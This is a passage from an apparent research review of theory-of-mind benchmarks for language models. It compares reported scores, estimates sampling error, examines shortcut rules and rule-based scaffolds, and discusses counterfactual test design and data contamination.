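| Direct prompting | GPT-5.4 | fused | October 2026 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Direct prompting | Gemini 3.5 Flash | fused | October 2026 | 96.0 | 57.0 | 76.5 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | fused | October 2026 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | fused | October 2026 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 |

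*UserHarness* reaches 98.5% from text alone, although a version made only of rules gets 91.3%.

The rows aren't all comparable, because researchers often copy scores for older methods from earlier papers. Liao and colleagues list 58.1% for ThoughtTracing, while *Algorithmic Primitives* lists 69.0%. *Algorithmic Primitives* lists a human score of 82.5%, which matches the score of people who had only the text. PDDL-Mind therefore looks better there than it does against the 93.0% scored by people who also watched the video.

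Papers can also compute averages differently. The "All" column above gives belief and goal questions equal weight, as the benchmark does. *Algorithmic Primitives* reports 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than 72.4%, apparently because it averaged the seven question types for the simpler methods but the belief and goal scores for PDDL-Mind. This makes PDDL-Mind's advantage look about three points larger than it is.

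GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models that Liao and colleagues prompted directly. *UserHarness* also used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only inside its scaffold, so those scores don't measure what either model can do alone. Later models may well do better on goals than the table suggests.

### Why goals remain hard

Belief questions state the agent's goal, and most can be answered from the latest action alone. In 2024, GPT-4 answered these questions from the true state of the apartment instead of the agent's belief, a mistake newer models mostly avoid. Models still have trouble with goal questions, and the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash show where.

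| Type (accuracy, %) | Gemini, direct | Gemini with PIP-ToM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 94.0 | 100 | 95.8 |
| 1.2 False belief | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 66.7 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief | 90.7 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| 2.3 Goal, updated belief | 2.7 | 98.7 | 83.3 |
| 2.4 Goal, future actions | 68.0 | 81.3 | 88.9 |

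Gemini's 57% on goals is an average of very different scores. Gemini gets nine in ten questions right on type 2.2 but 2 of 75 on type 2.3. Without type 2.3, its goal average would be 75%. PIP-ToM raises the goal average by 34 points, 24 of which come from type 2.3.

GPT-4 also got only 2 of these 75 questions right in 2024, and Jin and colleagues suspected that it was choosing something in the container the person had opened as the goal. *Algorithmic Primitives* describes one error that fits this explanation. Karen opened a microwave with chips in it and didn't take them. GPT-4o had a correct record of this but still answered that she was looking for chips.

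If Gemini makes the same mistake, most of its deficit on goals comes from one wrong assumption about how people search. That is less serious than a general inability to infer goals, and much easier to fix with a scaffold. The assumption wouldn't explain the whole deficit, because Gemini also gets about a third of type 2.1 and 2.4 questions wrong, and even with PIP-ToM it scores lower than people on type 2.4.

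### Two scores for GPT-5.4

Liao and colleagues report 73.8% for GPT-5.4 with direct prompting. *UserHarness*, published in May 2026, reports 48.7%. The two direct prompts are almost identical, so their wording can't explain much of the 25-point gap.

The most obvious difference is that *UserHarness* used only the text, while Liao and colleagues used fused input. People also do worse without the video, but only by about 10 points, and not on short-term beliefs. GPT-5.4's belief score must have fallen too. If it had stayed at 98%, the model's total would have been at least 49% even with every goal question wrong. If the goal score stayed at 49.7%, the belief score must have fallen to about 48%.

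Missing video alone doesn't explain such a fall well. Fused input may also help by presenting the events more clearly than the original prose. GPT-4o's results with PDDL-Mind are consistent with this, since a structured list of events helped it even before the program had checked them.

Some of the missing points may have been lost on answers that the marking program couldn't read. *UserHarness* counts these as wrong and doesn't report how many there were. If they explained the whole gap, and GPT-5.4 was otherwise as accurate as in the later test, about a third of its replies would have been unreadable. That seems high for a strong model, but other results in the same paper look like formatting problems. On ToMi, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 6.2%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 54.5%.

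The text evidently contains enough information for a better score. *UserHarness* also tested GPT-5.4 with a prompt to assume each option is true and look for contradictions, and its score rose to 63.3%. A prompt to keep a running list of observations, beliefs and actions gave 62.8%. Running both kinds of input with the same prompt and settings, and counting the unreadable replies, would show how much each factor contributes. Until then, 73.8% is the more informative figure because it comes with separate scores for beliefs and goals.

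### Scores on MuMA-ToM

| Method | Language model | Belief (%) | Social goal (%) | Belief about another's goal (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| LIMP | GPT-4o | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| PDDL-Mind | GPT-4o | 88.7 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 88.8 |
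| Direct prompting | GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

Here GPT-5.4 does better with no scaffold than GPT-4o does with AutoToM, and its score doesn't drop sharply on goal questions. One reason may be that the social-goal questions state the speaker's belief, so the model only has to recognize, for example, that Jessica was misleading Kevin. The texts are also much shorter than MMToM-QA's, and the relevant remark is easy to find.

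Setup affects scores on this benchmark too. GPT-4o scored 50.6% when Shi and colleagues showed it the videos, 63.6% with fused input in *AutoToM*, and 41.8% with step-by-step prompting in *Algorithmic Primitives*. GPT-5.4 scored 75.7% in *UserHarness*, about ten points lower than in the later test. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore be due entirely to setup.

Social goals are still PIP-ToM's weakest area, and with GPT-4o it does worse on them than PDDL-Mind. Removing the adjustments from PIP-ToM lowered its social-goal score from 84.3% to 67.7%, while removing the separate records of who heard what left the score almost unchanged, so keeping those records isn't enough to answer these questions.

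### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without this kind of reasoning on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, which did not include MMToM-QA or MuMA-ToM.

| Accuracy (%) | HiToM: nested beliefs | ToMATO: conversations | ToMBench: varied mental states |
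|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

Reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, and the results on HiToM were mixed. HiToM has questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. On this benchmark, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest, and most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers came from very long responses. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation can harm this kind of reasoning, because a model has few ways to check its intermediate steps and may change a correct answer to a wrong one.

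Their token limit may be a simpler explanation for some of this. They limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where English text would reach that limit. Many of the errors may be unfinished answers. This would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning early and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. An experiment with a much higher limit would show whether reasoning itself does any harm.

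HiToM offers up to 15 possible answers, and when Gong and colleagues removed the list, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. With the list, its reasoning had often tried to justify each option. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the list was removed. The list seems to distract some models and help others, so a multiple-choice score partly measures how a model handles options.

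The closest evidence for joint inference is in *UserHarness*, and it is also mixed. The two prompts that asked GPT-5.4 for more structured reasoning raised its MMToM-QA score by about 14 points but lowered its MuMA-ToM score by 7 and 11 points. Longer answers brought no reliable gain across the models tested. The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. A longer chain of thought won't help with Mary if the model starts by assuming that she wants whatever she found.

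### How far chance could move the scores

Even with the setup fixed, a score would change somewhat if the benchmark had different questions of the same kind. For n independent questions and a true accuracy of p, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Each goal type in MMToM-QA has 75 questions. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 11 points either way, so the difference between 45% and 55% on a single type is not meaningful. The margin is smaller for scores near 0% or 100%. With 2 of 75 questions right, the plausible range is roughly 1% to 9%, so chance does not explain Gemini's failure on type 2.3.

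For all 600 questions, the formula gives 4 points either way at 50%. But these questions come from only 134 videos, or about 4.5 per video. If a system misreads a video, it may get several questions wrong at once, so the questions carry less information than 600 independent ones would. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per video and ρ is how strongly results within a video go together. If ρ is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1.7, and the 600 questions are worth about 350 independent ones. The margin becomes 5.2 points. In the extreme case where a system gets either all or none of a video's questions right, it would be 8.5 points.

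Liao and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two systems' scores by resampling whole videos. They draw 134 videos at random, allowing repeats, keep all the questions for each, and recalculate the difference. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, PIP-ToM's advantage over AutoToM on MMToM-QA was 19.2 points, with an interval from 13.4 to 24.9. The advantage is real, but its size is uncertain by several points, even though both systems answered the same questions.

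Rerunning a system with different random seeds measures only the randomness in the system's own behavior. Liao and colleagues did this three times with another small model, InternVL3.5-8B, and report an average of 86.9% with a standard error of 0.22 points. The standard error from the choice of questions would be about 1.4 points, six times as large, even if all 600 questions were independent.

Small differences between top scores could easily be due to chance. PIP-ToM's scores with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on MMToM-QA differ by three questions out of 600. Its 95.5% is higher than the human 93.0%, but people answered only 120 of the questions, so sampling error alone could move their score by up to 4 or 5 points. PIP-ToM's one-point lead over people on MuMA-ToM is also uncertain, because the human score comes from only 90 questions. But the 39-point gap between people and directly prompted GPT-5.4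 on MMToM-QA's goal questions is far too large to be due to chance.

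## Checking for shortcuts

GPT-5.4 answers 98% of MMToM-QA's belief questions correctly, but that doesn't prove that it infers beliefs. A benchmark can contain shortcuts, regularities that let a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Neural networks relied on shortcuts in BIB and AGENT, for example by predicting that an agent will take the easier route. MMToM-QA also has shortcuts, which follow from the definitions of its question types.

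### Rules that fit the question types

In types 1.1 and 1.2, a person is about to open a container, and the question is whether she thinks a certain object is inside. Jin and colleagues define these types so that the right answer is always that she does, wherever the object really is. In type 1.3, she has passed a container without checking it, and the right answer is always that she thinks the object isn't there. A model could therefore get all 300 belief questions right by answering that she thinks the object is inside if she is about to open the container, and that she thinks it isn't otherwise.

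This rule gives the right answers for Elizabeth, Jennifer and Charles. It ignores what the containers hold and even which object the question is about, so it can't distinguish a true belief from a false one. It also works without the video. Charles's walk past the fridge appears only in the video, but the text alone shows that he ends up heading for the dishwasher.

Type 2.2 is even easier. The question about Mark asks whether he wants a water glass or a cupcake, supposing he thinks there is no water glass in the cabinet he is walking to. By definition, the answer is the object not mentioned in the supposition. A program can find it by comparing the words of the question, with no information about Mark or the apartment.

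In types 2.1 and 2.3, the person has already seen one of the two objects and left it, so the answer is the other one. To apply this rule, a program has to look up what was in the places the person visited. The rule also works for William in type 2.4, who closed a cabinet with a wine glass in it, but the definition of that type doesn't guarantee that the rule always works.

The definitions imply the following scores for a program that uses these rules and guesses when none applies:

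| What the program reads | Belief (%) | Goal (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and options only | 66.7 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| Also the list of actions | 100 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| Also the contents of the apartment | 100 | 87.5 | 93.8 |
| People, with video and text | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |

The first three rows are calculated, not measured, and assume that every item fits its definition and that the program never misreads the text. In the first row, the program always answers that the person thinks the object is there, which is right for two of the three belief types. Even this program, which never reads the story, would score much higher than GPT-4o, which got 44.0% with direct prompting.

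Shortcuts may have raised some of the models' scores. Among the goal types, Gemini 3.5 Flash did best by far on type 2.2, the one whose answers can be worked out from the question alone. GPT-4 reached 100% on the same type when given two sample questions. These may have taught it the pattern, but they may also have helped it understand an awkwardly worded question.

The belief rule works because the benchmark models people as sensible and as having a single goal. Such a person opens a container only if she thinks the goal object might be in it. A designer could break the rule by giving her two goals. Suppose she wants a cupcake and a plate, has just seen a cupcake in the microwave, and is walking to a cabinet to get the plate first. She thinks there is a cupcake in the microwave, but the rule implies that she doesn't, because she isn't about to open it.

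### UserHarness with and without a model

A real rule-based program comes close to these calculated scores. *UserHarness*, published in May 2026, describes a scaffold that reconstructs a person's mind by repeating a short loop:

1. **Observation.** Of everything true in the world, keep only what the person could see or hear.
2. **Belief.** Update her previous belief using that observation. If something changed without her noticing, her old belief stays as it was.
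3. **Action.** Work out what she would do, given her belief and her goal.
4. **World.** Update the world to include the effects of her action, and start again.

When the loop reaches the moment of the question, the system checks each option against the record and chooses the most consistent one. For example, the option that Mary wants chips conflicts with her closing the cabinet that contains them.

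A language model translates the story into facts, checks the finished argument for contradictions, and answers the question itself if the rules don't produce an answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this role, the system scored 98.5% on MMToM-QA, the highest score reported on that benchmark. The choice of model made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 96.7% in the same system, compared with 43.3% with direct prompting.

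In a separate experiment, a model could replace the scaffold's answer whenever it classified the argument as flawed. This lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks for every model tested, because many of the rejected arguments were correct.

The researchers also built a version that never calls a model and uses fixed procedures to read the story, track what each person saw, and choose the answer.

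| Accuracy (%) | Rules only | Rules with Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.4, direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 91.3 | 98.0 | 48.7 |
| MuMA-ToM | 93.7 | 95.8 | 75.7 |
| ToMi | 100 | 100 | 79.7 |
| HiToM | 86.4 | 87.1 | 72.1 |
| BigToM | 6.75 | 95.4 | 86.9 |

GPT-5.4 did better on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM in the later tests with fused input. On MMToM-QA, adding Qwen3-32B to the rules produced 40 more correct answers out of 600. On MuMA-ToM, the rules alone matched the human score of 93.5%.

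The score of 6.75% on BigToM is strange, because guessing between two options would give about 50%. When the rules reach no conclusion, the program is supposed to choose a default option, which should also be right fairly often. Either the default was nearly always wrong, or most of the undecided questions counted as errors. The rules probably failed because BigToM's stories are in free prose, whereas fixed templates produced the stories in ToMi and HiToM. The low score therefore shows that these rules can't handle varied English, but not that BigToM requires a deeper understanding of minds.

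The researchers refined their rules by looking at the test questions and stories, though not at the answer key. But someone who reads the question about Mary can tell the right answer without a key, so the scores show how well rules can do on items that the researchers have studied. The researchers could test how general the rules are by freezing them and running them on new material, such as Jin and colleagues' 120 questions about real people searching two other apartments.

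### Shallow items or a small theory of mind

These results may mean that the items are shallow. *UserHarness* raises the concern that benchmarks susceptible to this kind of scaffolding may overestimate models' theory of mind. But the rules could also be a small theory of mind. They keep a person's beliefs separate from the world, change those beliefs only when she sees or hears something, and derive her actions from her beliefs and goals. An inverse-planning model does the same with probabilities. The rule that Mary doesn't want the chips she left behind is the earlier calculation with 0.05 and 0.95 rounded to 0 and 1.

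For ToMi, the second interpretation seems right. The program records who was in the room when each object moved and answers based on where a character last saw the object, which is almost all that attributing a false belief to Sally requires.

The first interpretation fits MMToM-QA's belief questions better, since a rule that doesn't represent beliefs is enough to answer them. A result from Liao and colleagues supports this. They tested a variant of PIP-ToM that, where possible, matches the evidence directly to the options without inverse planning. Direct matching was possible for 290 of the 300 belief questions, and all 290 answers were correct. The goal questions are less shallow, since most require a program to track what the person saw.

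In MuMA-ToM, the rules classify directions as help if they lead to the object and as hindrance if they lead away from it. This works because the question states what the speaker knows, so the rules don't need to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate hindrance.

People wrote the scaffold's rules, even where those rules deserve to be called a theory of mind. A high score is therefore good evidence that the scaffold works, but weak evidence about the model inside it. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* gives an idea of how much the human-written rules contribute. With PDDL-Mind, GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA fell from 88.3% to 74.9% when the model had to write the rules for tracking events itself.

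### Clever Hans

Researchers had similar doubts about language models before MMToM-QA existed. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models on six tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. They compared the results with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. The best model did about as well as this baseline on several tasks, and worse on a test of recognizing social blunders.

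In their most informative experiment, Shapira and colleagues used false-belief stories by Michal Kosinski, who had concluded that theory of mind had emerged in language models. The character has a false belief in every story, so a model that always predicts a false belief would get them all right. Shapira's team added variations of a kind Tomer Ullman had proposed, in which a small change means the character should know the truth. For example, if the container is transparent, the character can see that the object is gone.

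GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects but 0% on the versions with transparent containers, where the older model davinci-002 had scored 66.7%. GPT-4 also scored 0% when the object was on a container instead of in it, compared with 71.4% for davinci-002. Newer models had therefore improved on the original stories but become worse on versions where the familiar plot didn't apply.

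Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. People rarely tell stories in which somebody sees an object and correctly believes it is there, so training on internet text biases models toward surprising endings. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a question as relevant, including a misleading label that the character can't read. In either case, the model's answer depends on how stories usually go, not on what this character can see.

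These scores are for models from 2023 and don't show how current models would do. The method is still useful because, when every story in a set has the same kind of answer, a model that has learned the plot can score as well as one that follows the character's perspective.

### What models learn from training on these tasks

If a model can learn theory of mind from benchmark items, training on some benchmarks should improve its performance on others. Two 2025 studies tested this using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards the model if the answer is correct.

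Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three benchmarks: HiToM, ExploreToM (false-belief stories designed to be hard for models) and FANToM (conversations that people join and leave). Accuracy rose sharply on the benchmarks used in training, for example from 27.0% to 91.5% on FANToM. On a fourth benchmark, OpenToM, which they left out of training, the model scored 59.2% before this training, and the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%.

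Changing the form of the answer removed most of the gain. On FANToM, the models had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about false beliefs. When they had to list everyone who knew a certain fact, the best trained model scored 45.9%, up from 43.0% before training.

Sarangi and Salam trained a model on questions with one to three levels of nested belief and tested it on all four levels in HiToM.

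| Accuracy (%) | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, reasoning step by step | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| After training on levels one to three | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

After training, the model did best on the questions that should be hardest, including those at a level it had never practiced. A model that worked through the characters' beliefs one by one would have more chances to make a mistake at higher levels. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model was exploiting statistical patterns in the dataset. One possible pattern is that the answer to a deeply nested question tends to be an early location, because the whole chain of beliefs stops updating when one character leaves early.

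Lu, Zhang and colleagues found more transfer in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on HiToM-style and ExploreToM stories. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on ToMi, which was not used in training, rose from 47.8% to 80.2%. The two studies' results may differ because their tests resembled the training material to different degrees. ToMi's stories have the same rooms, containers and departures as HiToM's. OpenToM has longer narratives and also includes questions about things such as how full a container is.

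The smaller models' reasoning largely disappeared as their scores rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88% shorter. Fine-tuning on the answers alone worked as well as or better than reinforcement learning on most tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating mental states step by step.

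That claim is reasonable for written reasoning, but a model could also track beliefs internally without writing them down. The written reasoning of one of the larger models did contain useful information. GPT-4o-mini did better on the four-level questions when it was given that reasoning with the conclusion removed.

Rewording the stories is a better test of what the models learned. Lu and colleagues rewrote the plain ExploreToM stories as natural narratives with extra detail. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 96.0% to 78.0%, still well above the 45.4% it got before fine-tuning. Part of its gain therefore depended on the style of the training stories, but the rest survived the rewording.

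Both studies trained models to track beliefs but not to infer goals. MMToM-QA has no training questions, so a model cannot learn the rules for each question type from labeled examples, but a programmer could still write those rules by hand.

### Baselines and balanced answers

A designer can find many shortcuts by running programs that shouldn't be able to pass. A question-only baseline gets the question and the options but no story. If it does better than chance, the wording reveals some of the answers. A rule-only baseline gets the story too, but uses simple rules that leave out the ability being tested.

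The question-only baseline needs some answered items to learn from. A filter like EgoToM's, which uses language models that have seen no answered items, would probably have kept MMToM-QA's type 2.2 questions, since GPT-4 got fewer than half of them right without examples. Training a simple classifier on half of the items and testing it on the rest would reveal the pattern.

Balancing the answers makes such patterns less useful. Within each item type and each kind of final action, both answers should be correct equally often. Shuffling the options so that (a) and (b) are right equally often isn't enough if "she thinks it's there" is still right for every item of a type. Lu and colleagues dropped ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions from training because the answers were so lopsided that they kept the model from learning to reason correctly.

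*Algorithmic Primitives* proposes that designers run PDDL-Mind on their own benchmarks as a further check. Errors that remain when PDDL-Mind's record of events is correct are better evidence of trouble reasoning about beliefs and goals. The record also needs checking. In one item, GPT-4o classified a kitchen cabinet as a location, so the program treated the cabinet as something David couldn't open and stopped tracking him.

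Asking a model to explain its answer can reveal that the answer was lucky or superficial. *MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues) tested models on scenes from 30 films and found that the models often couldn't coherently explain the correct answers they had chosen. But explanations are hard to mark. *MovieGraph-ToM* based 30% of the mark on word overlap with a reference answer, so a good explanation in different words could lose points.

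### Changing one fact at a time

Paired counterfactuals are a more direct test. The designer changes only one fact in an item and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should and not otherwise. BigToM does this with its true-belief and false-belief versions. Shapira and colleagues recommend giving credit only when a model gets both a hard question and its easier partner right.

Liao and colleagues extended the idea to groups of four, using 50 scenarios adapted from HiToM. In each scenario, a character sees an object at location A. The object then moves to B or C, and the character either sees the move or doesn't. The right answers about where the character thinks the object is are:

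| | The object moves to B | The object moves to C |
|---|---|---|
| The character doesn't see the move | A | A |
| The character sees the move | B | C |

A model that always gives the object's real location gets the bottom row right and the top row wrong, and a model that always gives the first location does the reverse. Both score 50% on individual questions but never get a whole group right. Each version also has a question about where the object really is, which serves the same purpose as the control questions in the Sally-Anne experiment.

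All four systems in the comparison used GPT-4o:

| Accuracy (%) | Real location | Character's belief | All four beliefs in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100 | 57.0 | 6 |
| AutoToM | 99 | 57.5 | 18 |
| PIP-ToM without separate records | 100 | 61.0 | 12 |
| PIP-ToM | 100 | 98.5 | 96 |

Adding the separate records for each character raised PIP-ToM's accuracy on beliefs after unseen moves from 22% to 99%, while its accuracy on the object's real location stayed at 100%. Without the records, all 78 of the system's wrong answers about unseen moves gave the object's real location. The system tracked the object correctly but failed to separate the real location from what the character knew.

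This is a convincing test of the records, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o can work out what people see. PIP-ToM builds the records from access information supplied with the list of events, so GPT-4o is given much of what it would otherwise have to work out. GPT-4o alone got only 3 of the 50 groups completely right.

The comparison also shows that MMToM-QA's belief questions measure little of this ability. PIP-ToM scored 97.7% on those questions even without separate records. AutoToM scored 96.7% on them but only 57.5% on beliefs in the paired test. Nothing in MMToM-QA moves without the person's knowledge, so a system can do well there and still fail when something does.

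Scoring questions in groups makes a test harder for people too. FANToM includes a stricter score that gives credit only when every question about a conversation is answered correctly, and *Algorithmic Primitives* notes that people score noticeably lower on this measure than on single questions. Designers therefore need human scores for whole groups as well as for single questions.

The same method could test goals. If the first cabinet contained a condiment bottle but no chips, and Mary still closed it, she would probably want the chips. For type 2.2, the designer would have to change what Mark does, because the shortcut uses only the question. He could open the cabinet, see a cupcake but no water glass, and close it. If he thinks there is no water glass inside, he probably wants one, so the correct answer would be the object mentioned in the question and the shortcut would fail.

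A pair of stories that tests joint inference would have to change the goal and the belief together. If James closes a fridge that contains apples but no wine, he probably wants wine and had expected to find it there. If the fridge contains wine but no apples and he does the same, he probably wants an apple and had expected to find one there. A system would get credit only if it identified the goal and the earlier expectation correctly in both versions. A program could still pass with two rules, that people leave what they don't want and that they look where they expect to find what they want. Those rules would at least connect a belief to a goal, unlike the shortcut for MMToM-QA's belief questions.

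## Checking for contamination

A test without shortcuts can still give misleading scores if the model, or the people who built a system around it, saw the questions beforehand. This is contamination, and it can happen in three ways. The model's training data may contain the test items (item exposure) or many stories with the same plot, such as retellings of the Sally-Anne task (template exposure). Researchers may also adjust a method while looking at the public test items, so that it fits them better than it fits new ones (tuning on the test).

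Training on questions of the same kind as a benchmark's can raise scores about as much as training on the benchmark's own questions. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the scores of language models with different additions to their training data on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. With nothing added, 41.8% of the models' answers matched the key exactly. The figure was 53.4% with the test itself added, 52.7% with noisy copies of the test, and 52.4% with clean examples of the same kind but none from the test. Most of the gain therefore came from training on this kind of question, which a search for exact copies of the test would miss.

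### What each benchmark exposes

| | BIB | AGENT | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | 2021 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Are the answers public? | yes | yes | yes, in the same file as the questions |
| Item exposure | unlikely for models trained only on BIB's episodes | unlikely for the two original models | possible for language models trained since 2024 |
| Template exposure | deliberate, through related training episodes | deliberate, through training on the same trial types | possible |
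| Tuning on the test | possible | possible | known for *UserHarness* |

The networks tested on BIB learned from its training episodes, not from the web, so the main risk is tuning on the test data. Gandhi and colleagues chose the measure of surprise that gave higher scores, and they presumably used test pairs to do so, since the training episodes have no implausible endings. The adjustment was small, and their models still failed most of the tasks.

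IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) announced the release of AGENT, whose test clips show either "expected" or "surprising" behavior. Template exposure is easy to measure on AGENT because Shu and colleagues controlled the training set. When they left out a trial type, ToMnet-G's accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Item exposure would matter more for a large video model trained on web data, because the test clips might be in its training data.

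MMToM-QA is the benchmark most exposed to contamination. Jin and colleagues provide a file with all 600 questions, each with the letter of its correct answer. Their text-only version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is about one megabyte, while the videos are about 250 gigabytes. A company collecting training data from the web could therefore easily pick up the questions and answers without the videos.

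### No direct tests so far

BIB, AGENT and MMToM-QA appear to have no published contamination tests. Wei and colleagues call existing theory-of-mind benchmarks highly susceptible to contamination, but they don't test whether it has happened. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included older theory-of-mind datasets.

A high score alone doesn't show whether a model saw the benchmark's answers in training. GPT-4o scored 44.0% on MMToM-QA with direct prompting and 95.0% inside PIP-ToM. Its training data was the same in both cases, so remembered answers are a poor explanation for the higher score.

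*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies three direct tests for contamination to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of 513 questions. On a sample of 100, rewriting the questions to refer to things indirectly lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The third test, which checked whether models could reconstruct parts of the questions, flagged 72.5% on average. The three methods ranked subjects in the same order, but the first and third gave such different percentages that neither can simply be taken as the share of contaminated questions.

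Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data. Developers can, but *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that they may miss reworded copies of benchmark items if they search only for long runs of identical words. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have asked developers for tools to check whether a given text was in the training data.

### What scores below chance rule out

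Very low scores are evidence against memorized answers. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the answers and gets a share a of the remaining questions right. Its accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × a

A model that recalls a fraction m of the answers should score at least m, so its score sets an upper limit on m. Gemini 3.5 Flash got only 2 of the 75 questions like Mary's (type 2.3) right, so even allowing for chance, it can't be recalling more than about 9% of those answers. Its score is no better than GPT-4's in Jin and colleagues' original tests, so having the answers online for more than two years evidently did not help.

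The limit applies only to stored answers that the model uses. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguished storing test examples from using them to raise a score. Gemini received fused input, whose wording differs from the public file, so it might have stored an item without recognizing it. The argument also doesn't cover question types with high scores, such as type 2.2.

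*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reprints scores for the version of MMToM-QA that replaces the names of objects and places with letters. GPT-4o scored 74.5% on belief questions and 39.8% on goal questions in this version, higher than the 55.7% and 32.3% it scored with fused input and ordinary names. If it had been relying on remembered wording, replacing the names should have lowered its scores. The prompts and input also differed, though, so this adds only weak evidence against contamination.

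### Ullman's alterations

Researchers have studied template exposure in language models much more directly. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of those stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*.

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Most of Ullman's changes to these stories give the character a way to know the truth. In one exception, Sam can't read, so the label means nothing to her. In another, the question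 is about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness* repeats the experiment with newly written stories because newer models may have been trained on Ullman's paper. It gives two points for a right answer with a right explanation and one for a partly right response. The last column below averages the scores of four reasoning models (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini) on two questions per change.

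| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer, 2023 (%) | Reasoning models' score on new stories, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 94 |
| Sam can't read | 98 | 81 |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97 | 94 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 | 88 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 | 13 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97 | 0 |
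| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97 | 100 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | not reported |

GPT-3.5 failed all eight altered versions of the task, though its answers could depend on trivial details. When the bag was transparent and the prompt asked what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes, it favored popcorn, the right answer. An accidental double space in the prompt switched its answer to chocolate.

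Ullman argues that failures on altered stories should count for more than they do in an average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems but can't do 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. He also warns that publishing the altered stories would help later models pass them without showing what they had learned.

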